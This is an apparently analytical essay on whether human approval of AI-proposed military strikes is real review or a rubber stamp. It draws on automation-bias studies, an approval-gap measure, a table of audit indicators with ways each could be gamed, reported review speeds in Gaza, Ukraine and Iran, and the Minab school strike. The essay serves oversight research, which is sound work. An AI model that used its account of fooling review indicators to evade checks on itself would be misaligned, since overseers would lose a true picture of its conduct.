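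Approvers get some feedback, since someone assesses the damage after a strike. If that assessment covers only whether the weapon destroyed the object, every false approval may be reported as a success. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a long run of such reports could plausibly make an approver more likely to say yes, just as truthful feedback made searchers more likely to say nothing was there.

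Telling approvers that a false approval counts nine times as much as a missed target might reduce the bias, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) gives this idea modest support. Unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger influence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment that tested seven remedies, only one of which improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy interrupted the search with short bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done on those. It also produced more false alarms, as one would expect from moving c without raising d′.

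### Leaning on the machine when time is short

In all these searches for rare targets, people judged the images without a machine's verdict, but an approver always has one, because proposing a target amounts to judging it valid. An approver who trusts that verdict needs less evidence of their own, which lowers c. Researchers have tried using this shift to measure how much soldiers rely on rifle-mounted devices that tell friend from foe.

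In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarizes related work by Rice and Keller, in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. People under time pressure followed the aid and matched or beat it. The follow-up suggests that time pressure helps in this way only when the target is hard to find.

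Participants relied much less on automation in a 2004 drone simulation by Ruff and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe. Each participant was in charge of two or four aircraft, and software proposed new routes and target identifications. Participants used this help more when time was tighter, but still rarely.

Rieger and colleagues found that time pressure did not make people rely more on the aid. The aid was right 85 percent of the time, and its sensitivity of 2.59 was between that of people given 10 seconds and people given 5. The 5-second group would therefore have done better by following the aid more, but it didn't. The researchers point out that earlier experiments had imposed much stricter time limits and that their own task was fairly easy.

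The result of the most recent experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), fell between the earlier ones. In it, 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They said whether the faces matched, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that they knew to be right 92.3 percent of the time, and then answered again. They changed their answer in 17.7 percent of cases after a 2-second view and 14.8 percent after a 10-second view.

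That difference need not mean that hurried people trusted the system more. Their first answers were worse, so the system disagreed with them more often and gave them more occasions to change. Hua and colleagues also expected hurried people to accept more of the system's mistakes, but found no significant increase. After a wrong verdict, accuracy fell by 44 percent of its initial level in the 2-second condition and 31 percent in the 10-second condition. Because the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces produced the same general pattern without reaching significance.

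People's confidence in their own answer predicted whether they switched to the system's answer better than viewing time did. They switched about as often when the system was wrong as when it was right. When it was wrong, they switched in 33 percent of the cases where they had only guessed and 7 percent of those where they had felt certain. When it was right, the figures were 30 and 7 percent.

People may rely on a machine more when their own evidence is poor, which would explain much of the disagreement. Time pressure would then increase reliance when the task is hard enough for lost seconds to matter, but have little effect when a glance is enough. Approvers would rely on the software most when judging a car in a village, where the software is also likely to be weakest, and least when judging a launcher in a field.

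Making the machine more reliable doesn't clearly solve this. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis in which an aid that was right less than about 70 percent of the time was worse than no aid. Reliable aids improve performance on average, but people over-rely more on a highly accurate aid when it is wrong. Rovira and colleagues found this in a simulated command task, and the review covers other work with the same result. Operators may therefore find it harder to catch a good classifier's occasional serious mistake than one of a poor classifier's frequent mistakes.

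People can also come to rely on a machine less the longer they use it. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, reports a two-hour simulation in which 131 people monitored several drones at a deliberately undemanding pace. Their accuracy on the harder surveillance task declined over time, especially when the aid was unreliable, and they came to rely on the aid less. So accuracy can fall during a quiet shift too, and growing blind trust in the aid cannot explain the decline in this study.

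### Decisions about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make participants feel that lives were at stake, as they are not when a student judges passport photographs. Participants were first reminded that mistakes could kill children. They then saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

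| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants gave up many correct answers on the robot's advice, even though the advice was worthless and the robot had told them it could be wrong. In the online experiment, a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that the target was a civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy, so the wish not to kill had some influence, but it did not prevent most of the reversals.

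The task was close to a memory test, since participants could not go back and check, whereas an approver with live video can. Their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 percent. The experiments are good evidence that uncertain people defer to a machine even when they imagine that lives are at stake, but someone looking at a clear picture of a launcher would probably reverse their answers less often.

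In one respect, though, real approval may invite more deference than the study by Holbrook and colleagues. An approver usually gets the machine's answer before looking at the scene, whereas Holbrook's participants gave their own judgement before seeing the robot's. In target-detection experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, described by Chen and colleagues, people who saw the machine's answer together with the scene tended to rely on it too much, while those who answered first tended to stick to their own judgement even when the machine's was better. Holbrook's participants deferred despite answering first, which conflicts with the finding that people who answer first tend to stick to their own judgement.

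*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decision-making, found a different result. Participants received advice on ethical dilemmas from a robot or a human. None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The type of question may explain the difference, since most people feel entitled to an opinion on whether to sacrifice some people to save others, but a machine may seem better informed about whether a grey blur held enemies. People's accounts of their own reasoning are also weaker evidence than a count of how often they changed their minds.

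Experiments on shooting do measure d′ and c. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024), military personnel decided whether to shoot targets that could be friends or foes. When the targets were unclear, d′ fell and participants became more willing to shoot, so they hit more enemies and more friends. The threat of an electric shock made them respond sooner and with less confidence but did not measurably change d′. Unclear targets therefore impaired accuracy more than the threat of a shock did, though experimenters can ethically create only limited fear.

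Researchers have varied the time limit in a related laboratory task, where people must quickly decide whether to shoot someone who may be holding a gun. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports that participants set a lower criterion for shooting Black targets than white ones. The bias shows up as wrong decisions when participants have 630 milliseconds to respond, and as differences in how fast they respond correctly when they have 850. An extra fifth of a second or so seems to be enough for people to correct a biased first impression. An approver's review takes far longer, but the software's label might create a first impression that needs correcting in the same way.

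No published study appears to have measured d′ and c for lethal decisions at different request rates. Holbrook and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the number of requests. The passport experiments varied the pace and measured both d′ and c, but no one's life depended on the decisions, and even the slowest pace allowed only ten seconds for each.

One obstacle is the time such a study would take. At 30 proposals an hour with one in ten invalid, a participant meets 24 invalid proposals in an eight-hour shift. If the participant approves half of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 20 percentage points either way. At 120 an hour, the participant meets 96 in the same shift, so hurried approval takes much less time to study than careful approval. A researcher who raised the share of invalid proposals to save time would also change the participants' reasons for approving.

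## When has approval become a rubber stamp, and how can that be measured?

An approval is empty to the extent that the approver is as likely to say yes to an invalid proposal as to a valid one. A simple subtraction measures this:

approval gap = share of valid proposals approved − share of invalid proposals approved

An approver who never errs approves every sound proposal and no faulty ones, which is a gap of 100 percentage points. The gap is zero for someone who approves everything or who refuses one proposal in ten at random. The definition does not depend on attention or good faith, so a conscientious person's approval can still count as a rubber stamp.

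In the earlier example, where ten of a hundred proposals were invalid, the approver who made the fewest possible errors had a gap of 44 points when unhurried and about 4 points when hurried.

No particular gap marks the point where approval becomes a rubber stamp. Even a careful review can't reach 100 points when the evidence is misleading, so a fair benchmark is the gap that competent reviewers achieve on the same proposals with unlimited time. If they reach 60 points and the approver on shift reaches 5, the approver's review has mostly stopped working.

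### Ninety-seven approvals out of a hundred

Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, three of them invalid, and two approvers each approve 97 of the 100. The gap between the approval rates for valid and invalid proposals is 100 points for the approver who refuses the three invalid ones, but its expected value is zero for the one who refuses three at random.

The refusal rate becomes informative when compared with the machine's error rate. If ten of a hundred proposals are invalid and the approver refuses only two, at least eight invalid ones are approved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for human oversight of AI in software security, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing.

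A long unbroken run of approvals indicates that approval has become a rubber stamp, but a short one doesn't prove it. If the machine is wrong once in 100 proposals and the approver catches half of its errors, there is still about a 61 percent chance of 100 approvals in a row. The chance falls below 5 percent only at about 600 in a row, or 20 hours of two-minute reviews.

Someone also has to measure the error rate by independently investigating a sample of proposals. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of checking AI-drafted work, gives the rule of thumb that an auditor needs about 300 cases without an error to show that a machine errs less than once in 100. Few armies at war will independently investigate that many proposals.

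Short reviews are suspicious, but they don't prove that approval has become a rubber stamp, since participants in the search-munition experiment were both fast and accurate. The 20-second reviews reported from Gaza would not by their length alone prove that nobody was judging the targets. Review time can prove only that a particular check was not completed. For example, an approver who answers after ten seconds has not watched all of a 30-second video clip.

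### How much of the decision was the person's?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure a closely related quantity, the person's share in determining what a person and a machine do together. They divide the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The person, the machine or both may do each part.

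Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that detects objects and labels each one as a target or not. They calculate how often each combination of machine label and human decision would occur. The inputs are how common real targets are, the person's d′, the machine's d′, and how serious each possible error is relative to the others. They assume a rational person who knows how good the machine is and requires less evidence that an object is a target once the machine has labelled it one. With enough records from real use, an analyst could count the combinations instead.

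The measure itself is a ratio:

human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision whether to attack, and Y is the machine's label. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome known in advance has none. H(X) is an outsider's uncertainty about the person's decision before seeing the label, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The share ranges from zero, when the label completely predicts the decision, to one, when it gives no clue.

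Take 100 objects, of which the machine labels 50 as targets and proposes to attack them. The approver says yes to all 50 and attacks none of the rest. Half of the objects are attacked, so H(X) is one bit. But anyone who knows the label also knows the decision, so H(X | Y) is zero and the human share is 0/1 = 0. The same attacks would have happened without the approver. (The calculation has to include the objects the machine did not propose. Among the proposals alone, a person who always says yes leaves no uncertainty to divide up, and the ratio becomes 0/0.)

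If the approver refuses five of the 50 proposals, each proposed object has a one-in-ten chance of refusal, which is 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The other 50 objects have none, so the average over all 100 is 0.235 bits. With 45 attacks in 100 objects, H(X) is 0.993 bits, and the human share is 0.235 divided by 0.993, or 24 percent.

The ratio is 24 percent whichever five proposals the approver refused. Refusing five family cars would be valuable, but refusing five proposals at random would leave the approval gap at zero. An approver who ignored the machine and tossed a coin over every object would have a ratio of 100 percent. The ratio therefore measures independence from the machine, and an analyst also needs the approval gap to see whether that independence improved the decisions.

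In Douer and Meyer's main numerical example, the human share falls below 20 percent once the machine's d′ is more than double the person's, and is close to zero once it is more than triple. Better targeting software therefore shrinks the approver's share even if the approver remains careful. The share is higher when the person and the machine's designers weigh errors very differently. In one such case it reached 40 to 50 percent even though the machine's d′ was three times the person's. An approver who cares much more about civilians than the designers did may influence decisions a good deal despite being worse at recognizing targets.

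The model can give a person the same share whether they are in the loop or on the loop, because they receive the same information in both cases. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that this result depends on ignoring time. Under management by exception, an overloaded person contributes nothing to the attacks that go ahead without their response.

The model also assumes that people's behaviour is stable, so an analyst would have to calculate separate shares for the start and end of a tiring shift. Another assumption is that the person and the machine see different kinds of evidence, such as a camera image and a radio signal. An approver who sees only the video that the classifier has already used probably has less to add.

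### Who feels responsible, and who is

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model with the behaviour of 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed a classification system's output. Some students saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and others saw harder ones. Every student worked with both an accurate system and a less accurate one.

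| Person | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

When the less accurate students had an accurate system, they contributed almost four times as much as predicted, and this made the results worse. With the system, they reached a d′ of 2.0, while the system alone reached 2.3. A force that simply told its approvers to override the machine more often could also get worse results.

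Afterwards the students rated how much they had contributed. Once Douer and Meyer put the ratings and the measured shares on a common scale, the two matched closely. The students judged the responsibility of another person in the same position much as they judged their own. But their feeling of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. Approvers' own reports are therefore useful evidence of their contribution, but they partly reflect the approvers' opinion of the software.

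These students relied too little on a good machine, which is the opposite of the worry about approvers. The different conditions could explain this. Two in five items were defective, and the students learned after every answer whether they had been right. An approver may see few invalid proposals and never hear about the mistakes.

These measures don't determine who deserves blame. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility, which they measure, from a person's assigned duties and from legal and moral responsibility. Suppose two approvers each say yes to every proposal. One had live video and two minutes per proposal but didn't look, while the other had five seconds and no video. Both have a human share of zero, although the first was negligent and the second had no real choice.

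Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force staff college paper, calls the second approver's position a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person answers for the outcome but lacks the power to control it. A low human share can help that person at an inquiry, because it suggests that whoever designed the job left the approver little influence.

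The share is also an average over many decisions, so it can't assess a single strike. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two measures for that purpose. One compares the person's final belief about the target with the beliefs that the machine's information alone and the person's own observations alone would have produced. The closer the final belief is to the machine's, the smaller the person's contribution. The other measures how reasonable the choice was:

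reasonableness = exp(value of the chosen action − value of the best action)

Both values are expected values, given what the person knew. The best choice scores 1, and a choice two units worse scores 0.14. The units are arbitrary, and if an analyst doubles the scale, the same choice scores 0.02, so a court should not put much weight on the number.

A greater problem is that the formula takes the person's knowledge as given. An approver who never opened the video might have made the best choice available to someone who had seen only the software's label. The two measures would then show that the approver contributed nothing but made a perfectly reasonable choice, even though the approver was at fault for not opening the video.

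### Why honest approvers miss things

An approver can sincerely believe that every approval is right and still have a small approval gap. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself. Olson describes a study in which a flight-planning aid sometimes did not account for where bad weather was heading, and pilots often followed its risky suggestions. Another reason is habituation, in which people respond less to a request the more often they see it. Habituation builds up over a shift, whereas automation bias can affect the first proposal of the day.

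Olson and Sarter's simulation of management by consent shows how a person can look for problems in the wrong place. Pilots had trouble spotting conflicts when the automation did more than they expected. Thirty pilots each flew eight descents, all of which contained a conflict. In some, the air traffic control clearance had incompatible goals. In others, the aircraft's automation carried out the clearance wrongly, and pilots missed these conflicts especially often.

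Olson explains this using the way pilots monitor automated aircraft. They no longer scan all the instruments but check that the system is doing what they expect. On some aircraft, for example, choosing a different runway also deletes the altitude limits for the descent. A pilot who asked only for a new runway has no reason to check the altitudes. Similarly, an approver who confirms that the software has aimed at the right truck might not notice that it has also switched to a larger warhead.

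In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the dissertation behind this research, Olson (1999) found that pilots did worse when they trusted air traffic control highly, and also when they trusted the automation little. Telling approvers to distrust the software may therefore not help much. They may also need to question people they normally rely on, such as the analyst who linked a car to an informant's report.

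### What the approval log can show

Several recent proposals for overseeing AI would judge approval by the records it leaves. Under *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a bank could not claim that people approve an AI system's actions merely because its settings require approval. Its logs would have to show that reviewers take time and sometimes change or reject proposals. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the system counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists similar indicators for software security. Most of these indicators could also be applied to weapon attacks, though with some obvious weaknesses.

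| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time against the time needed to open the evidence | Answers that came before the approver could have looked | Whether the approver was thinking | Wait before clicking |
| Evidence opened | Videos and files nobody looked at | Whether the approver understood them | Open everything and close it again |
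| Refusals and changes | Fewer refusals than the machine has errors | Whether the approver refused the right proposals | Refuse a quota, or make trivial changes |
| Judgement recorded before the machine's verdict | How often the person disagrees independently | Errors that both make | Enter the same answer every time |
| Test proposals known to be wrong | How many invalid proposals the approver catches | Kinds of error that nobody included | Learn to recognize the tests, or set easy ones |

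A record of what the approver opened is probably more useful than a record of the time spent. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, all 20 reviews that included a look at a line exposing the error corrected the figure, and all 16 wrong figures that got through came from reviews without such a look. But a real screen may be harder to read. In a simulation that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

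Comparing review times across cases makes them more informative. An approver who spends 12 seconds each on a launcher in a field and a car in a village is probably not examining both. An average review time would not reveal this. A compulsory delay before the "approve" button works would lengthen both reviews without necessarily improving either.

Refusal rates can mislead when drones operate in swarms, because after the approver refuses to attack a car, another drone may propose the same car a few minutes later. An approver who refuses an invalid proposal half the time will approve at least one of three independent attempts 88 percent of the time. If the drones kept proposing the target regardless of the answer, the log would still show a seemingly healthy refusal rate of 50 percent for such proposals. Analysts should therefore also count refusals by target, and the software should show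 the approver when someone has already refused the same target.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases too. That advice applies well to weapon approvals, because an independent reviewer who reads 20 refusals and 20 approvals can see whether the reasons make sense, which counting clicks can't show.

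Approvers cannot easily record their own judgement of an attack before seeing the machine's, because the proposal itself identifies the object as a target. To make this possible, the software would have to show them unlabelled objects, including some it had rejected. This would measure their own judgement better but add work for people who are already overloaded.

These indicators are most useful when analysts compare quiet hours with busy ones. Suppose 10 percent of the machine's proposals are invalid, and an approver refuses 8 percent of all proposals at 20 an hour but 2 percent at 60 an hour. In the busy hours, the approver accepts at least eight in ten invalid proposals. But if the busy hours coincide with an enemy attack, there may be more real targets and the machine may be right more often, which would justify some of the fall in refusals.

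### Proposals that are wrong on purpose

Test proposals avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer. The tester might take old video of a car that proved to belong to a family, give it the usual label and confidence score, and insert it among the real proposals. The system records the approver's answer and blocks the order before it reaches a weapon. Hsu and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for banks, with false but harmless proposals that the system intercepts.

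To measure the approval gap, a tester needs both invalid proposals and old proposals known to be valid, because an approver who refused everything would catch every invalid one. The tester should deliver both kinds at quiet and busy times.

If one proposal in 50 is an invalid test, an approver who handles 30 an hour meets about five in an eight-hour shift. Collecting 100 answers takes about 21 shifts. If the approver catches 70 of the 100, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. A commander could assess a whole unit sooner by pooling its approvers' results, though this might hide one person who approves everything. The invalid tests take about 2 percent of the approvers' time, and adding the valid tests takes more.

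The results may still overstate how well approvers catch invalid proposals. Adding invalid proposals makes them more common and so easier to catch. Testers also tend to include errors they have thought of. Approvers may learn to recognize old footage by the season or the picture quality, which is why *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test material secret and changing it regularly. A commander who wants good results could choose easy cases, so someone outside the unit should choose the cases.

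A test that starts at the approver's screen also covers only the last step. In Kabul, the error probably began earlier, when analysts connected intelligence to the wrong house and car. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how many deliberate flaws get past automated monitors and human reviewers at AI developers. A military equivalent would plant an error early in the process and check whether the analyst, lawyer or commander stops it. That would be harder to run safely, because more people would act on false information before anyone blocked the order.

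### A test with 1,053 software testers

AI agents that write and run software similarly ask their users for permission, and their makers can count how often users approve or refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could hardly have given informed approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

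According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans, so they evidently don't agree to everything. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, so careful people could in principle have approved 97 percent of them.

Anthropic then had an outside firm run a test of the kind described above. The firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. The testers caught the command 13.6 percent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

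Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing most manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Someone authorizing an attack would presumably check more carefully.

The figures still give a rough estimate of the approval gap. The testers approved about 86 percent of the dangerous commands, while ordinary users approve 97 percent of all prompts, a gap of about 11 points. After 50 prompts, the gap is about 2 points. Both estimates are imprecise because they compare two different groups, and the people with long sessions may have been less careful from the start.

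## How fast are strikes being approved in current wars?

No armed force has published how many invalid proposals its approvers refuse, or how long they spend on each proposal. The available figures come from journalists, think tanks and officers' speeches, and most don't count approved attacks.

| Figure | Where | What it counts | One person's time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 an hour with Maven, 30 without | US military, one officer | Targets the officer signs off | 45 seconds, against 2 minutes |
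| 1,000 an hour | US Army, as a goal | Targets chosen or dismissed | 72 seconds, if 20 people share the work |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Iran, 2026 | Targets struck | Unknown without the number of approvers |
| 20 seconds each | Gaza, one intelligence officer | People whom software had marked as militants | 20 seconds |
| Up to 12,000 a week | Ukraine | Enemy equipment that software detects in video | Unknown, since many detections never become proposals |

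### Forty-five seconds a target

The figure of 80 an hour comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, in which a US targeting officer compared work with and without Maven Smart System. Without it, the officer's pace was 30 an hour, which matches the two-minute review assumed earlier. At 80 an hour, each target gets 45 seconds. In that review, 45 seconds covered only looking for civilians and reading the damage estimate, so someone or something else would have to check the target's identity.

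But the person signing off may have been an analyst validating a detection, for which 45 seconds may be plenty, rather than a commander authorizing an attack. The figure is also what one officer said was possible in an hour, so the average over a shift may be much lower.

How much checking the officer needs to do depends on how often the software is wrong. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. An officer checking labels of that quality should be rejecting many of them. But these figures are from 2024 or earlier, and CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then.

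*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how long a single approval took. It also compares an exercise with a war, since the corps fired live rounds at practice targets, where a wrong identification kills nobody. Probasco gives no error rate for either cell.

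The same study is an early source for the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that runs Maven's image analysis, repeated the goal in a 2025 speech. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) presents it as a rate Maven can already reach, but Whitworth described it as a "new vision" that Army leaders were trying to meet, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025).

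If the 20 people in that cell split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, and one person settled each case, each person would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all had to review each case, they would have 24 seconds each on average. A single commander approving all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each. To give every target a two-minute review, the Army would need 34 people working without pause, or about 48 at the 70 percent utilization planners use.

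The goal is less alarming because it includes dismissing targets. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 are not worth attacking and each take 30 seconds to dismiss. The 20 people would then have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100. The goal could therefore allow careful review or almost none, depending on how many cases are easy.

### A thousand targets on the first day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Two approvers on duty around the clock could have spent two minutes on each of 1,000 targets and been idle about 30 percent of the time, so the total is weak evidence that anybody rushed the final approval.

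Most targets on the opening day of a planned campaign are probably selected in advance, so the important checks should have happened before that day. Those checks showed some sign of strain. The Washington Post reported that officials had added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Each location came with extensive intelligence, some of it years old.

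The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), which attributes the campaign to the United States and Israel together. That is about 430 a day, less than half the pace of the first day. Individual reviews may still have become harder, because a force has to rely more on targets of opportunity as it works through its prepared list.

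Manson has since reported much larger numbers for the system's daily capacity. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's figures as about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models to Maven and 5,000 afterwards. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, gives a figure of 100 a day before Maven. Reviewing 5,000 targets at two minutes each would take 167 hours, slightly more than the 160 hours a 20-person cell could work in an eight-hour shift if nobody did anything else.

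Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the war that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. In the same statement, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he said that AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Neither claim shows how long the final decision takes.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers had described it anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, handling "dozens of them every day", and feeling useless "apart from being a stamp of approval".

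According to +972, officers often used the 20 seconds only to check that the person was a man, although a sample check had found Lavender wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Checking a person's sex would catch few of those errors. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, so if the same error rate held across the whole list, it wrongly marked as many as 3,700.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This is only a limited rebuttal, because the officers described what they did, not what the rules required. However, six anonymous accounts cannot establish an average review time for an army, and the military has not published logs that could.

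The 20 seconds also covered only part of the process. According to Vision of Humanity, analysts first decided whether someone or something qualified as a target, and a more senior intelligence officer could then confirm the strike. The time the senior officer took is not public.

A lack of time doesn't obviously explain such short reviews. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. At two minutes each they would take two hours, which fits easily into a shift unless the officer has a lot of other work. Reviewing all 37,000 people for two minutes each would take about 154 eight-hour shifts, which a large army could staff.

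But two minutes would not be enough to establish whether a particular man is a militant. If it takes a day to connect a name, a phone and a face to reliable evidence, checking the same list would take 37,000 working days. A list of people marked by software can therefore take far longer to check than an equally long list of rocket launchers.

### Twelve thousand detections in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and other cameras and feeds its detections into Delta, the country's command system. The maximum of 12,000 detections a week is 71 an hour, day and night. If a person took 40 seconds to confirm each one, the work would fill about 17 eight-hour shifts a week. Many units could share that work easily, but a single headquarters with two analysts would quickly fall behind.

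The people who filter these detections validate targets, ration munitions and consider whether an attack might escalate the fighting. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian officials say Avengers is meant to filter information for human judgement. The article raises the concern that exhausted analysts may end up validating targets without really checking them, but it gives no refusal rate or review time for Ukraine.

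An approver who is short of munitions has a reason to reject some strikes. This protects civilians only if the approver rejects strikes on targets that may be misidentified. A commander with ten drones may well reject the least valuable targets instead, and so could strike a possible command post rather than a confirmed truck.

A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. People who have to search for the rest have less time to check the targets the software found.

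### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which has conducted the most authoritative public inquiry so far, reported in September. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media have given higher figures.

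AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission concluded the school building was "the intended point of impact". The mission ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the compound. It called the school clearly identifiable and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike the same day. The US government did not answer the mission's requests for information, so the mission could not determine who approved the target or what that person had looked at.

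The Pentagon's investigation should answer those questions. An official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Investigators sent findings to Central Command in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said the review then had to go further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By late October, the Pentagon had neither published its findings nor set a date for doing so.

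Most of what is known about those failures comes from satellite images and anonymous officials. In 2013 the school and the base were part of one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The military's target records did not reflect the change. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

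Bloomberg's sources, as summarized by EconoTimes, said the records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

This account is compatible with Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which appears to contradict it. People failed to correct a record, software passed it on as a recommendation, and other people accepted the recommendation. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also blames human error in handling old data, but finds it almost certain that AI tools played some part in preparing the attack.

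Officials have disclosed little about AI's role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons. Central Command declined to comment on the attack on the school, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It also reported that the language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final call. Nobody has published evidence that software ordered the attack.

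### Would a longer look have saved the school?

The target file was wrong, so another twenty minutes reading it would probably have changed nothing. An approver who spent a minute comparing the label with a recent satellite image might have caught the error. The fence had been there for about ten years and would at least have been a reason to ask about the building.

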